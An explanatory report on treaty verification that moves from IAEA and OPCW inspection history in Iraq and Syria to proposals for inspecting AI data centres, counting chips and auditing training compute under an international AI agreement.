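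The larger plants were elsewhere. Iraq was installing calutrons at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and building a similar plant at Ash Sharqat, farther north. It worked on the bomb at Al Atheer, south of the capital, and extracted uranium from phosphate ore at Al Qaim, near the Syrian border. Ordinary safeguards hardly covered uranium at such an early stage of processing, so the declared account could balance perfectly, as at Dimona, while the secret plants had their own supply.

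Foreign intelligence agencies did little better than the inspectors. American planners initially listed two nuclear targets for the 1991 air campaign, and inspectors later identified more than twenty nuclear sites.

The programme became known because Iraq lost the war and had to let inspectors go wherever they asked. An Iraqi engineer who reached American forces described the calutrons. Laboratories also found traces of enriched uranium on the clothes of foreign hostages Iraq had held at Tuwaitha. In September, three months after the lorry chase near Fallujah, another team in Baghdad found papers on bomb design. Iraqi guards kept the team in a car park for four days because it refused to give the papers back.

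Inspectors learned Iraq's full plans for the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from the fuel. Inspectors had counted the fuel accurately in November 1990, but Iraq was already preparing to take it once they had gone. Allied bombing interrupted the work.

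### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA could make some changes without a new agreement. In 1992 its board asked states to submit the design of a nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency also began to take swabs at places its inspectors could already enter. It needed the Additional Protocol of 1997 for wider powers. Most of the protocol's main provisions correspond to something Iraq had hidden.

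| What Iraq hid | What the protocol provides | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calutron research at Tuwaitha | The state describes every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors can ask to enter any of them | The state may limit what they see inside |
| Uranium from Al Qaim | The state declares its uranium mines and the plants that process the ore | The state may leave one out |
| Manufacture of enrichment equipment | The state declares workshops that make certain parts, and reports some exports and imports | A violator may use parts that are not on the list |
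| Plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat | Inspectors can ask to take samples at an undeclared place | Somebody has to find the place first |

The agency looks for undeclared sites by comparing a state's declarations with information from other sources. It buys commercial satellite images, reads scientific papers and trade records, and accepts intelligence from governments. A longer declaration helps because it gives analysts more statements to check. If a state declares a building as a warehouse and a satellite image shows a power line large enough to supply a small town running to it, the agency can ask the state what the power is for. Tarmiya, which needed a great deal of electricity, might have attracted attention this way.

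The protocol also allows wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect air, water or soil across a region to look for signs of a plant whose location they don't know. But the IAEA's board must first approve the method, and the agency must consult the state about it.

States can decline the protocol altogether, which is the biggest gap. In a 2026 statement to the IAEA's board, the EU called such protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material, and urged states without one to adopt it. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006, resumed in 2016 under its nuclear deal with six world powers, and stopped again in 2021.

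Even binding obligations depend on the state's cooperation. According to IAEA (2026), Iran told the agency on 2 February 2026, after attacks on its nuclear sites, that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Later that month the agency stopped all fieldwork in Iran because of the military conflict. In June, the head of the IAEA told its board that inspectors had recently made a routine visit to the Bushehr power plant but had not inspected any other declared nuclear facility in the country during the reporting period. Without access to declared sites, inspectors are even less able to check undeclared ones.

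### Why states have not used challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, which seems to provide what the inspectors in Iraq lacked. But no member had requested one by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The organisation carried out about 6,600 routine inspections in its first twenty years.

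The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised in Slovakia with real chemical agents. Many governments have done less to prepare. By the end of that month, 51 of the 193 members had not named the border crossings that a team should use, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies it could use. About a quarter had not met the requirement for two-year visas. A team might therefore spend the first day of a real inspection on paperwork.

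States have often accused others of violating the ban on chemical weapons. The UK government told the OPCW's Executive Council in March 2026 that Russia habitually used prohibited chemicals. Stricker (2026) writes in *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* that the United States, Israel and several Western allies believe Iran has long had an illegal programme.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors verified that all of these chemicals and all 27 declared production facilities had been destroyed. But chemical attacks continued, and the OPCW kept finding gaps in the declaration.

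In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired 76 missiles at the Barzah research centre near Damascus, five months after an OPCW team found nothing there that broke the convention. Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross asked why governments with enough intelligence to choose targets had not requested a challenge inspection instead. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argues that they should have requested one and examines the likely reasons they did not.

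Countries may fear asking for an inspection because one that finds nothing strengthens the accused. Laura Holgate, a former White House official, warned that an OPCW team that found nothing in Syria would give Russia, President Assad's ally, "ammunition to discredit the organization's efforts". In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors opened the containers in a Saudi port and found none.

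An accuser can lose in this way even when the accusation is true. If a government is 70 percent sure that a site contains a violation, and an inspection would find a real violation 40 percent of the time, the government has only a 28 percent chance of proving its case. After a clean result, it should still put the chance of a violation at about 58 percent, but the other side can cite an official report that inspectors found no violation.

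**Fear of retaliation.** Syria could have responded to an American request for an inspection by demanding one of an American site. Greengarden suggests that several states make the request together, so that no single state becomes the target, and expects the Executive Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. But blocking a request takes three-quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes, so the council could not block Syria's request if eleven members refused to vote against it. Greengarden relies on the same threshold to protect the original request.

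**Fear of revealing sources.** A state that requests an inspection has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could reveal its sources. In 2000 the United States alleged that Iran had several thousand tonnes of chemical weapons but never requested an inspection. Jonathan Tucker, an American weapons specialist, thought the United States might have been unwilling to disclose its intelligence. Greengarden argues that Syria was different because victims had published thousands of videos of the attacks. Those videos are good evidence that someone used chemical weapons, but they seldom show where the weapons came from, and an inspection request has to name a site.

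**Powerful allies.** Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. Russia had only one of the 41 votes, so it could not have blocked a request on its own. But if Assad had turned the inspectors away, or they had found evidence of a violation, Russia could have vetoed any punishment in the UN Security Council. A state that expected a veto would have had little to gain from requesting an inspection.

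States also had less confrontational options. The OPCW set up a team to question Syria about its declaration, sent fact-finding missions to the sites of attacks, and inspected Barzah twice a year under a decision of its council. These measures avoided a formal challenge but gave Syria more control over access. The OPCW could not start a formal challenge itself, because its secretariat "cannot initiate any investigation", as its head reminded members in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025).

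Events since Assad fell in December 2024 suggest how much these methods missed. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 declared locations and says that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons experts and collected thousands of pages of documents. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets resembled those used in the 2013 attack.

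In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and hidden munitions to its declaration, according to its foreign minister (Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*). The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, confirmed that its teams had verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). Despite this cooperation, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo after someone reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

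The OPCW had been right for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but it did not know where most of the missing items were. A single challenge inspection would have covered one of more than a hundred sites, so Greengarden probably expects too much of it. A series of them might have found something, or at least forced Assad to refuse openly. The inspectors eventually got in because the government changed. An analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* thinks the new leaders cooperate because they want sanctions relief, "not because outside enforcement finally worked".

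### Three inspections or seven

When a treaty allows a fixed number of inspections each year, a country can request one without accusing another of a violation. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each inspection would investigate a tremor that might have been an explosion, and both sides expected most of these tremors to be earthquakes.

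War on the Rocks points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each government had made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and so how many suspicious tremors could go unchecked. The consequences depend on how many suspicious tremors there were and on how much cheating mattered. The table below assumes that inspectors choose tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit one.

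| Ambiguous tremors in a year | Chance of catching a test with 3 visits | With 7 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 25, of which 1 is a secret test | 12 percent | 28 percent |
| 25, of which 5 are secret tests | 50 percent | 84 percent |
| 10, of which 1 is a secret test | 30 percent | 70 percent |

Both offers would have seemed poor to a government that worried about a single test. But a country would probably need a long series of tests to develop a new type of warhead. A government that worried only about such a series could reasonably have accepted seven inspections, and perhaps even three, because a 50 percent risk of exposure each year might deter the Soviet Union from starting one.

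Better instruments could also have helped more than extra visits. If seismologists had identified 15 of the 25 tremors as earthquakes, three visits among the other ten would have been slightly more likely to catch a single test than seven visits among all 25. The United States had asked for 20 inspections a few years earlier, and reduced its demand partly because research showed that fewer Soviet earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions.

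The table overstates the inspectors' chances because they would have had to find a small, deep cavity somewhere in a wide area around the estimated location. But it also assumes that they would choose tremors at random, which understates their chances because they would have picked the most suspicious ones. The two governments never agreed on how large an area each visit would cover or how to choose which tremors to inspect, so even agreement on five visits might not have produced a treaty.

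### Who can trigger a visit

An agreement can let a member state or the inspectorate decide whether to inspect, or it can make an inspection automatic after a signal such as a reading above an agreed limit. It can combine any of these with a yearly allowance of inspections.

| Who or what triggers the visit | False alarms | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A member state | Few, because the accuser pays for its mistakes, but many real violations go unchecked | Falls on the accuser |
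| The inspectorate | Depends on the quality of its information, much of which comes from governments | Falls on its head and its governing board |
| An automatic signal | Possibly many, depending on where negotiators set the limit | Falls on the negotiators beforehand, and on whoever can explain a signal away |
| A yearly allowance | Expected, so a visit that finds nothing embarrasses nobody | Falls on the negotiators who set the number |

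When a state requests an inspection, the support it needs depends on the voting rules. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet entered into force, an inspection would go ahead only if at least 30 of 51 members voted for it. A request supported by 40 percent of members would succeed under the chemical convention but fail under the test ban. The test-ban rule protects better against frivolous requests, but it lets a violator avoid inspection by persuading enough members to abstain.

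An inspectorate's accusations can be more credible than a rival state's. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who analysed 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, note that findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But an inspectorate depends on governments for money, information and enforcement. The IAEA's ordinary safeguards agreements let it request a "special inspection" if a state's explanations are inadequate. In 1992 the agency's samples suggested that North Korea had extracted plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites that appeared in American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and the next month announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

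The IAEA was more cautious with Syria. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and IAEA inspectors who visited in June 2008 found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further access. The agency eventually concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, but it never demanded a special inspection. Its officials had the legal power to demand one, a power the OPCW's secretariat lacks, but they still had to consider what would happen if Syria refused.

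Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend automatic triggers for inspections under a treaty on AI, because then nobody has to decide whether to accuse. But violations are rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. With 1,000 monitored sites, two of them in violation, a detector that catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent sites would raise about 22 alarms, about 20 of them false. If inspectors can visit all 22 sites and the hosts treat the visits as routine, the false alarms waste only time and money. If the treaty allows seven visits, each violation has about a 29 percent chance of being both flagged and inspected. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but a violator who knew the threshold could try to stay just below it.

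## Inspecting AI data centres: proposals, notice and timing

Under a treaty that limited training compute, inspectors would do most of their routine work at declared data centres. A large data centre has halls full of metal cabinets called racks. Each rack holds several servers, and a typical server contains eight AI chips. Fast cables connect the servers so that thousands of chips can work on the same model. Outside the halls, transformers supply the electricity, and other equipment carries away the heat.

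No treaty provides for inspecting AI data centres, so the designs for these inspections come from researchers. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue on AI with China to prepare verification measures. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that any arrangement both countries could accept will need more research and testing.

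### What inspectors would do on site

The simplest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips stay in place. According to MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, inspectors would also examine chips for tampering and audit the site's security.

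Inspectors would count chips by matching serial numbers against the state's declaration. They would also check for tampering, because an owner might alter a chip to falsify its identity or evade a monitoring device. The security audit matters because a trained model is a set of files, which someone could copy over a network to a place inspectors can't reach, without moving any chips. Inspectors would use the cameras to detect chips being removed between visits.

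MIRI thinks inspectors could start this work almost immediately, because it needs access but no new technology. The summary suggests an arrangement like START's but doesn't specify how much notice inspectors would give or how often they would visit. A government could therefore accept every task on the list and still insist on one visit a year with a month's notice.

Inspecting only the largest sites would probably not be enough. Scher and Thiergart point out that a violator could spread a training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

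### A draft treaty with continuous inspection

MIRI researchers later drafted a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some existing models took more compute to train than the ban would allow. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount.

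Governments would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. Each government would submit a register of its chips, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so an owner could not explain missing chips by saying that they had failed and been thrown away.

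The draft provides for continuous on-site verification of declared sites, so it does not set a notice period or a frequency for routine visits. This could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. If these methods could not provide enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

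Military and intelligence data centres might get more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. A government planning a secret training run would have good reason to put it in one of these data centres. The treaty's technical body would coordinate the different levels of access, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

The draft treaty allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections a year in any one country. During the 24 hours, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left, which goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the treaty's executive council would have to agree unanimously to each inspection, and its first two members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of itself before the 24-hour period began. The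 inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each use their own intelligence agencies to run an independent verification effort. They also want chips kept in fewer places, partly so that other countries could more easily disable them if a government broke the agreement. A host that already fears its declaration could become a list of targets is likely to see this vulnerability as a reason to refuse.

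### National audits before international ones

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a slower route to an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. National regulators would first require companies to report large training runs and data centres. Auditors of the largest data centres could then receive ongoing, anonymised reports on how much the owners were using their chips. Later, regulators might inspect the sites to check for tampering and compare their findings with the reports. The international agency would monitor the national systems and eventually hold trial audits and inspections of its own.

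This order would let regulators learn how to inspect a data centre before they had to use an inspection to test a hostile government's accusation, much as British officials practised chemical inspections at their own sites. Companies could also work out which records they could safely show. But the early stages are designed to assure a government about the companies on its own territory. If the government itself were behind a secret training run, other governments would have little reason to trust its regulator's findings.

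To give states a reason to cooperate, Belfield would link inspections to the chip trade. Countries without a certified system of regulation would not be allowed to import advanced AI chips. This would put less pressure on China, which makes some of its own chips, than on a country that buys them all abroad.

### How quickly a data centre could break the limit

A site with 100,000 chips, each running at 40 percent of a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. It would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny.

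| Chips in use | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

These inputs are illustrative. The assumed speed is close to that of the H100, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations a second for numbers stored in 16 bits. But the same chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The MIRI researchers assume 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, and calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. With the table's inputs, they would take five years.

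Nvidia has sold faster chips since the H100, so the table probably overstates how much time inspectors would have. 100,000 chips four times as fast would reach 10^24 FLOP in under two hours and 10^26 in about a week. But it is harder to keep 100,000 chips busy on one model than 1,000, so the largest runs might achieve less than 40 percent of peak speed.

At any given computing speed, inspectors have a hundred times as long to catch a violation of a 10^26 FLOP limit as of a 10^24 FLOP limit.

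### How accurate a chip count has to be

Inspectors can count a site's chips to find out how much computing it could do, and count them again later to see whether any have left. How accurate the counts must be depends on how many missing chips would matter.

The draft treaty's registers could be up to 90 days old. In that time, a chip with the illustrative speed performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. If about 320 chips left a site just after one update, they could reach 10^24 FLOP before the next. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same period would take about 32,000 chips.

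At a hypothetical site that should have 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers, the owner has taken all the chips out of some servers and left the cases in the racks, where they look normal from the corridor. Inspectors open servers at random and always notice if one is empty. If 32,000 chips are missing, opening eight servers gives the inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding an empty one. If only 320 are missing, they have to open about 900 servers for the same chance. At ten minutes per server, that would take ten teams about 15 hours.

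An owner could put dummy chips in the empty servers. Inspectors could then have some of the chips run a short calculation under supervision, since a dummy could not do it and a slower chip would take too long. They would also have to check that no computer elsewhere was supplying the answers.

The electricity supply provides a rougher check. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts. A site with a 200-megawatt supply could run about 43,000 more chips. The owner may be planning to expand, but inspectors would know to look for another hall.

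An owner who knows the date of a count can borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones. Serial numbers make this difficult, because the borrowed chips should appear in the other site's register. Inspectors can also count the chips at both sites on the same day. Neither precaution works if the borrowed chips come from a hidden data centre and have never been in any register.

### Evidence that disappears in minutes

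A few days' notice does little to weaken most checks on a large site's equipment. An owner could not replace the transformers and cooling for 100,000 chips in a week. Moving 32,000 chips would mean emptying 4,000 servers, and cameras or satellites might show the lorries. Moving 320 chips is easier, because 40 servers could leave overnight in a few lorry loads. If the limit is low, an owner given notice could therefore defeat even a chip count unless cameras cover the exits.

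The running workload is a much bigger problem. Developers regularly save a copy of a half-trained model, known as a checkpoint, so they do not have to start again if chips fail. A violator who expects inspectors can save a checkpoint, stop training, and load a permitted program, such as one that answers users' questions. The inspectors will see a data centre doing what its owner declared. Once they leave, the owner can load the checkpoint and carry on training.

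A data centre loses little by switching to permitted work during an inspection, unlike a workshop that has to dismantle its machines. Suppose inspectors announce two-day visits one day in advance, and the violator does only permitted work for all three days. With twelve visits a year, it would lose 36 days, or about 10 percent of its training time, and its chips could earn money from ordinary users during those days.

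Unannounced visits help inspectors detect violations only if they can see the workload almost as soon as they arrive. The two-hour delay allowed at centrifuge plants would be far too long, because an operator could save a checkpoint and switch programs while inspectors waited to enter.

Stopping a run may leave traces, such as the checkpoint, the operator's activity logs and a change in electricity use. But the operator can encrypt the checkpoint or move it elsewhere, and can edit its own logs. Records are much more useful to inspectors if somebody else keeps them. An electricity company's meter readings, for instance, might show that a supposedly idle hall had been running at full power for a month, but not what it was computing.

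### How often inspectors would have to come

Suppose, generously, that inspectors arrive without warning and always recognise a forbidden training run when they see it. A daily lottery determines whether they visit a particular data centre, with odds that produce an average of four visits a year. The chance that they miss a 30-day run completely is (361/365)^30, or about 72 percent, so the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is about 28 percent. With an average of twelve visits a year, that chance rises to about 63 percent.

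| Length of the run | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 52 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 percent | 3 percent | 14 percent |
| 3 days | 3 percent | 10 percent | 37 percent |
| 30 days | 28 percent | 63 percent | 99 percent |
| 100 days | 67 percent | 96 percent | Over 99 percent |

A daily lottery is better than a fixed quota of four visits a year, because the operator never knows that the year's visits are over. Visits on known dates would be worse still, because an operator could just fit three 30-day runs between two quarterly visits. The yearly visits to Dimona left a similar gap.

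The lottery could be useful under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A government that wanted to exceed the limit at a single 100,000-chip site would have to train for about a month, and monthly visits would be more likely than not to catch the run. Whether that would deter the government depends on how much it wanted the model and what it expected to happen if inspectors found the run. The government could also train more slowly, using a fifth of the chips while the rest did permitted work. The run would then take about five months, so inspectors would almost certainly arrive during it, but they might not notice it among the site's other work.

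Under the draft treaty's limit, the same site could finish a forbidden run in a working day. Even weekly visits would have only a 14 percent chance of falling on that day, and the inspectors might arrive in the evening, after the run had ended. For visits alone to work, they would have to be so frequent that inspectors might as well be stationed at the site permanently.

The table also assumes that inspectors recognise every run they encounter. If they recognised one only half the time, independently on each visit, four visits a year would have about a 15 percent chance of catching the 30-day run. If the operator always had enough warning to switch programs, the chance of seeing the run in progress would be close to zero however often inspectors came.

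### Why the proposals add continuous monitoring

On occasional visits, inspectors can check roughly how many chips a site has, whether it has the power to run more, and whether chips they sealed or disconnected are still out of use. They can also check some restrictions on computing physically. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups can still run models for users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could examine the cables and network equipment, but they would still need to know that nobody had changed them between visits.

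Visits alone do not establish what working chips have done between inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways of detecting violations. Wasil and colleagues similarly expect data-centre inspections to detect unauthorised training only if the chips also keep some form of activity log.

If the operator cannot alter the log, inspectors who visit in March can detect a training run that ended in January. Advance notice would matter much less, because stopping a run before the inspectors arrived would not erase the record of it. The inspectors would still need to check that the log covered every chip and that nobody had tampered with it.

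Ordinary cameras can show that a chip has not left the building, which is why MIRI wants them. They cannot show what the chip is doing, since a rack looks much the same whether its chips are training a model or answering questions. The draft treaty therefore adds measurements of power, heat and network traffic, along with declarations of each workload. Inspectors might then repeat some of the declared work to check the declarations, but they would have to do so without exposing the owner's secrets, which is a separate technical problem.

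Scher and colleagues cite two precedents for monitoring on this scale. The IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and the American nuclear regulator places two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. But those inspectors work for the host's own government. Permanent Chinese inspectors at an American data centre would make the espionage objection much stronger.

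The proposals also differ in how soon they could start. Counting chips and installing cameras could begin almost immediately. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report that deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but that others would need major investment in new equipment. It forecasts that verifying rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

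Scher and colleagues think that until remote monitoring is reliable, a site would probably have to be either inspected continuously in person or switched off. Switching it off is much easier to verify. Inspectors could disconnect the power, seal the connection and return later to check the seal, and a week's notice would do little harm if nobody could replace the seal undetected. But the owner's chips, worth billions of dollars, would sit idle. Governments might therefore accept inspectors they would otherwise refuse, or they might reject the treaty.

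### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, 2026). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that an evaluator would have the access of an employee while the company was developing a model, including continuing access to the training systems. Extra checks would apply if the model showed certain dangerous abilities.

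Such an evaluator would avoid much of the problem with notice. A company can pause a training run for a two-day inspection, but it would struggle to keep pausing one for someone who is there every day. The evaluator could also talk to engineers, notice if their explanations changed, and follow a model from week to week. But few governments would give a rival's inspectors that much access to code and data.

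However, evaluators would mainly test whether a model was dangerous, whereas compute inspectors would check how many operations went into training it. An evaluator who knew one model well might not know that the company was training another in a different data centre. To verify a limit on compute, evaluators would also need an account of what all the company's chips were doing.

The pledges are voluntary and not part of any treaty, so if a company restricted or dismissed its evaluators, no other government would have the right to demand that it restore their access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting by companies does not replace external oversight. Independent evaluators would be better than self-reporting, but a foreign government would still want to know who chose them, who paid them and whether they could publish their findings.

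China has no matching arrangement. According to Zhao, its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but its current rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company during development. In his essay, Amodei also called for blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing has reason to ask whether the proposal is meant to make AI safer or to keep American companies ahead.

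Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research, to help enforce the draft's limits on that research. The US government would find an American auditor in a Chinese laboratory far more convincing than an evaluator chosen by the laboratory, but the Chinese government would find it far harder to accept the American auditor.

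## Checking what AI chips compute without exposing secrets

Inspectors could find out whether a working chip is training a model or answering users' questions by reading the program and its files. But these include the developer's code, its training data and the model's weights. The weights are the values that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. In a military data centre, the questions officers ask a model may be as secret as the model. Even an operator that was obeying the limits would therefore refuse to show inspectors everything.

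Inspectors don't need most of this information. To check a limit on training compute, they need to know how large each declared job was and whether the chips did any other work. The second check, which researchers call compute accounting, compares the declared jobs with the total computing the site did.

The accounting has to be very accurate if the limit is low. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use a tenth of that, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 percent of the site's work to rule one out. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for more than 99 percent. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would occupy the larger site for almost the whole month, so a rough estimate would be enough.

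Measurements from outside the chips give only a rough estimate of what they compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) reviews 20 proposed methods and cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from power use, network traffic and chip activity. But the operators were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such software on disguised workloads. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* describes power readings as unreliable for identifying workloads even when the operator hides nothing.

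More detailed readings can also reveal secrets. If a meter samples a chip's power use a thousand times a second, someone may be able to use the readings to work out the data inside the chip, even if the system encrypts it. Averages over longer periods avoid this danger and still show roughly how much the chip computed.

### Re-running pieces of a declared workload

Several methods use a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but it stops matching if anyone changes the file. An operator can give inspectors the string today and keep the file. Inspectors who check the file next year can then tell whether it has changed.

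To check a declared training run, the two sides would do the following:

1. The operator records the program, the data and the settings for the run.
2. During training, the operator regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and gives inspectors a commitment to each snapshot.
3. After the run, inspectors choose some of the intervals between snapshots at random.
4. The operator loads the snapshot from the start of each chosen interval, with the code and data, onto a small group of chips that both sides trust.
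5. Those chips repeat the training and compare the result with the operator's next snapshot. Inspectors learn only whether the two match.

If there are 1,000 intervals and inspectors choose ten, the check takes about 1 percent as much computing as the run. That is still a lot for a small group of chips. If the run took 30 days on 10,000 chips, 100 trusted chips would need about three days to repeat one interval. As with the sealed containers, checking ten random intervals would almost certainly expose an operator who had falsified a third of them, but would probably miss one who had falsified a single interval.

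The two results may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. Inspectors have to allow for small differences, and a dishonest operator could try to exploit the allowance. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run as an unsolved problem. Ansari classifies the method as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

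Even a perfect match shows only that the declared run was genuine. The operator may also have trained an undeclared model on the same chips, so inspectors would still need compute accounting.

### Recording traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results. A recorder on the cables between them could give the operator a full copy of the traffic and send inspectors only commitments to it. If inspectors wanted to check a particular afternoon, the operator would load the copy onto trusted chips, which would check that it matched the commitments and fitted the declared workload. Inspectors might find an undeclared run because its traffic would have passed through the same cables.

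A large site produces too much traffic to record in full. The Oxford researchers suggest recording only what enters and leaves each pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work closely together. A run that stayed inside one pod would go unrecorded, but it would be slow. A pod of 72 chips at the illustrative speed would need about 13 months to reach 10^24 FLOP, or just over three months if the chips were four times as fast.

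If the two sides don't trust each other's recorders, they could put two independently designed recorders on the same cable and let only the operator's keep a copy of the traffic. If the recorders produced different commitments, both sides would know that something was wrong.

The Oxford researchers think that monitoring devices outside the chips could take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. They are less sure about full-scale network recorders, whose cost, difficulty and development time are open questions. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown how to prove from the traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared workload. They think some recorders could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware beside each chip.

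### Attestation by the chip

With attestation, the chip itself produces the evidence. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software has the manufacturer's signature. It then calculates a commitment to the program it is about to run and signs it with its key. Inspectors can check the signature and compare the commitment with that of a program both sides have approved. They learn which approved program ran on which chip without seeing the data.

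Nvidia's H100 already has features of this kind. Nvidia designed them for companies that rent chips in someone else's data centre and want to keep their data from the owner. Under a treaty, the owner could be a government with a specialised laboratory and plenty of time to take the chip apart, and these features do not protect against that kind of physical attack. Researchers have also repeatedly found ways around similar protections in Intel's processors.

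Ansari argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. A government might alter a few chips in a laboratory, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. A hidden function added during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger, because every chip would have it. China would have to trust chips from Nvidia, and the United States would have to trust chips from Huawei. Checking the whole structure of a finished advanced chip destroys it, so inspectors could examine samples but not the chips in use.

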